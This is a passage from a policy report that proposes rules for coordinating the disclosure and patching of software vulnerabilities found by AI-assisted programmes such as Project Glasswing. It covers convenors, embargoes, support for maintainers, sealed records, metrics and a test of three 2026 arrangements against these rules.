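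| Government use | Agencies use reports only for defence and log every official who opens one | Goes further than the 2015 act; the log is inference |
| Embargo | Publish after 30 days, or at once if attacks begin or the flaw leaks | Anthropic's 2027 deadline for serious flaws and FIRST's principles; immediate release is inference |
| Maintainers | Let them join free, limit incoming reports and get paid help | Moussouris and the open letter on money; the limit is inference |
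| Small operators | Announce the date of an urgent patch a few days ahead, without details | OpenSSL did this in 2022 |
| Sealed record | Publish a hash of the minutes within a week, and the minutes 30 days after the flaw becomes public | Inference, building on Google's and Anthropic's disclosure methods |
| Outside review | Auditors examine closed cases each year and publish their findings | Inspectors general do similar work; extending it to companies is inference |
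| Expiry | End the arrangement after two years unless its members and funders renew it following a review | ANCHOR-CI has a two-year term; the link to a review is inference |

### Calling a meeting and choosing its members

With a written trigger, the decision to call a meeting would depend on the danger rather than on which executives are in town. Someone would have to check every serious report against the trigger, and a fixed rule will miss some cases, such as a flaw in a single supplier's product that controls hundreds of power stations. The convenor should be able to make exceptions if it records its reasons.

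The convenor clause is meant to prevent a business or a spy agency from controlling who learns of a flaw. An expert named Ji asked in IT Brew whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "in charge of these kinds of partnerships". An independent body would need staff on call day and night, even if emergencies were rare. It would also lack authority, since a bank's chief executive will come at once to a meeting called by the treasury secretary, but perhaps not to one called by a nonprofit. Officials could send the invitations on the body's behalf.

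Convenors have tended to admit large organisations, even when smaller ones could do more to fix a flaw. According to Liverton Security, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that Project Glasswing's first group left out many critical projects. Admitting more organisations requires more security checks and increases the number of people who could leak. A refusal can also reveal information about the flaw, because a company that learns it is unaffected can rule out its own code. Convenors should therefore wait until the flaw is public before explaining a refusal.

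Members may also be tempted to profit from what they know. Akamai recalled that in 2014 a few companies got early notice of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, and then advertised that they were already safe while suppliers of Linux were unprepared. But a strict rule against conflicts of interest would exclude almost everyone able to help. Amazon, for instance, ships its own version of Java and competes with Microsoft and Google in cloud computing. The clause therefore bars a conflicted member from voting on a rival's admission but still lets its engineers take part, though the remaining voters may know less about the software.

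The agenda clause is there to stop a discussion of patch dates from drifting into prices. It adds legal fees and, more importantly, delay. If attackers are already using a flaw, waiting half a day for a lawyer could do more harm than a careless remark. The convenor should have a standard agenda ready and a lawyer on call, and pay for both so that volunteers don't have to.

### Using the information

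Project Glasswing's original terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026). In May Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had been pressing privately for wider sharing.

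A dated label on each document would settle the question and prevent old secrets from staying secret by default. It would add little work beyond updating the labels. However, labels are not legally binding and don't prevent mistakes. In October, for example, a batch of Linux kernel bugs went to a public mailing list instead of the private security list. Mail software could block messages marked RED from going to public addresses, and the convenor could exclude members who ignore the rules.

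The limit on government use responds to cases such as the NSA's use of EternalBlue. Intelligence agencies would lose some opportunities, and a bank supervisor might lose evidence of negligence. Agencies could still use reports to detect attacks. The limit is hard to enforce because a spy agency can claim that it found the flaw independently. A log of who opened the report would show investigators whom to question, though it wouldn't disprove the agency's claim.

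An embargo should be short because secrets rarely last. Calif published the Java flaw early, on 17 November, because the details had leaked, and Oracle and OpenJDK released fixes that afternoon. In another case, researchers found a flaw in EDK II, code that nearly every maker of computer start-up software uses. They planned to disclose it in January, but the supplier AMI posted its fix publicly in September. Once the researchers noticed, EDK II's maintainers had to publish an advisory. Under the embargo clause, AMI's post would have counted as a leak, and a warning would already have been ready.

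A time limit disadvantages suppliers that need longer. In the checkout example, one supplier needs 40 days, so a 30-day limit would leave the shops it supplies exposed for the last 10. Those shops could switch off the delivery-instructions box, but many flaws have no such workaround.

Rushing a patch can also cause damage. Hackaday, citing Reuters, reports that experts and US officials blame rushed patches for recent outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. It adds that Microsoft's large November outage doesn't fit this explanation, because the faulty change had been running for more than three months. A supplier that shows steady progress could reasonably get a short extension, but the convenor should publish how many extensions it grants.

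### Maintainers and small operators

Finding flaws received far more support than fixing them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits when Project Glasswing launched, and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. If all of that $4 million went to fixing the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, it would come to about $790 per flaw.

The maintainer clause would correct some of this imbalance. One model is Akrites, which around 20 founding members launched in June to give critical open-source projects a shared response team, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A maintainer could also accept no more than, say, ten reports a week, with the embargo on each starting when it arrived. Anthropic already promises in its policy to pace its reports to what maintainers can absorb. Such a limit would leave some dangerous flaws unreported for longer, so finders should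 report the worst ones first. Paying engineers is the larger expense, and companies may object to funding repairs to code their competitors use for free.

Small operators mostly need time to prepare. Google found that at least one attack operation could turn a new patch into a working exploit without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for 22 November. Yet the previous week's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

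A notice that an urgent patch will arrive on Tuesday would let a hospital schedule staff. Sending the notice takes little effort, though each operator needs a contact who will read it. Because attackers will see it too, the notice should name the product only if operators can't prepare without knowing it.

### Records, review and expiry

The public still has no minutes from the April bank meeting. With a sealed record, the contents would be fixed at the time and released later. The early notices that Willis introduced at Project Zero are a useful precedent. The convenor could publish the meeting's date and a hash of its minutes, or publish the date later if revealing it alone would endanger users. The convenor should add a long random string to the minutes before hashing them. Otherwise, someone could guess at a short guest list and hash each guess until one matched.

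People may speak less freely if they expect the record to be published, and lawyers may demand it in a lawsuit before it is due to be published. The record should therefore list decisions, reasons and participating organisations, but not include a transcript. Officials could remove details that would still endanger users, as long as they explained each removal. Preparing a record for every meeting takes work, which is another reason to hold few meetings.

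Outside review addresses the risk that a convenor reports only the figures that suit it. Auditors would see the full record of closed cases, including those never made public. They would not see open cases, because that would give another group access to unpatched flaws. Auditors would need pay and security clearances, and qualified people may be hard to find outside the companies and agencies involved.

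An expiry date makes members ask whether the arrangement still helps. The best argument against one is the history of the 2015 information-sharing act, which has lapsed twice. In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called short-term renewals "counterproductive". Companies hesitate to share if they don't know whether their legal protection will last. The two-year limit should therefore apply to the convening body, while legal protection for information already submitted continues. Renewal will take staff time, and good engineers may leave if they doubt the body will survive.

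### What to measure

The convenor should publish six figures every three months, separated by severity.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to validate | Median days from receiving a report to confirming or rejecting it, including those still waiting | Staff can close reports without checking them |
| Time to patch | Median days from telling the supplier to releasing a patch, including unpatched flaws | It doesn't show whether the patch works |
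| Share patched | Percentage of each month's reported flaws with a patch after 30, 90 and 180 days | Suppliers may fix the easy flaws first |
| Duplicates removed | Merged reports as a percentage of all reports | A high figure may mean that finders are coordinating badly |
| Leaks | Percentage of embargoes that ended early because of a leak | Nobody counts the leaks nobody notices |
| Warning lag | Days between the first and last affected operators learning what to do | A warned operator may still not install the patch |

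Counting only finished cases would make a slow programme look fast. Suppose suppliers patch four of ten flaws after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other six are still unpatched on day 90. The average time to patch is 25 days for the finished cases, but the median for all ten is more than 90 days.

In the checkout example, officials warned the payment company on day 6, and shops using other companies learned of the flaw on day 47, so the warning lag was 41 days. No such figure seems to be available for any 2026 convening, though it would show most directly what outsiders lose. The convenor could estimate the lag by surveying a sample of operators after each case.

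Validation figures are the easiest to distort. The security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or downgrade reports without fully verifying them, according to Help Net Security's 15 November review. A clearinghouse under pressure to look fast could do the same. Auditors should recheck a random sample of its rejected reports.

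Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that without a baseline "nobody will ever know if this helped". Gold Eagle has been running since July, so it is too late to collect a baseline beforehand, but CISA could probably reconstruct one from older cases in VINCE. Anthropic's public dashboard is the closest existing example of how to publish such figures, because it separates the suspected vulnerabilities its models flag from those that reviewers confirm and suppliers patch.

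### Testing three cases

In this table, "met" means that public evidence shows the arrangement satisfied the substance of the clause. A clause that requires something to be public counts as "unmet" if there is no known publication.

| Clause | Bank meeting, 7 April | Project Glasswing | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Convenor | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Admission | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
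| Conflicts of interest | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agenda | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Labels | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Embargo | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| Maintainers | Unmet | Met | Met |
| Small operators | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sealed record | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Outside review | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
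| Expiry | Met | Unmet | Unmet |

Of the 39 cells, 20 are "unknown". The rules for some of them may exist in private. None of the three arrangements is a year old, so the first annual review isn't due yet. Mayer Brown noted in July that officials had not said whether suppliers in Gold Eagle would commit to writing patches.

All three fail the convenor test, for different reasons. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve have power over the banks they invited, Anthropic sells the model its members use, and Gold Eagle's managers include departments that supervise banks and gather intelligence. The convenor test may be the hardest clause to satisfy, since the organisations with the most information usually have an interest in it.

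Some of these passes are generous. The bank meeting satisfied the expiry clause only because it was a single event, and it may not have needed an embargo if nobody discussed a specific flaw. Project Glasswing passes the embargo test because Anthropic has published deadlines for flaws it reports itself, although those deadlines are longer than 30 days until January. Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle pass the maintainer test because maintainers can apply or submit reports, but neither has published evidence of enough paid help.

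### Choices that remain open

The first dispute is whether any of this should be compulsory. Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the open letter contains appeals but no penalties. Moussouris wrote that voluntary investment is "clearly not sufficient", and the number of unpatched open-source flaws supports her view. But it would be better to make the convenor's duties compulsory, especially publishing its rules and results, and to require reports only of flaws under attack, as the EU does. Limiting reports in this way keeps the store of secrets small.

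A government convenor has legal powers, intelligence about attackers and public money. An independent one is more likely to win the trust of finders who fear spying or punishment, but it needs funding. The CVE catalogue shows the danger of relying on one source of funding. *Policy Pulse* describes the planned amendment on the catalogue's future as a response to a funding scare in 2025, when the programme depended on an annual contract. An independent body with several years of public funding and a mixed board seems the best compromise for routine cases. Officials could still call emergency meetings, provided they followed the same rules on records and admission.

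Software and the suppliers who must patch it operate across borders. The open letter calls on governments to coordinate internationally. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was preparing, at the request of Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. But a single international list of unpatched flaws would give many governments the chance to exploit them.

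National bodies could share a case number, the affected product and a publication date, and send technical details only to the suppliers writing patches. Hospitals in Germany and the United States would then get the same warning on the same day, and neither government would need a copy of the exploit.
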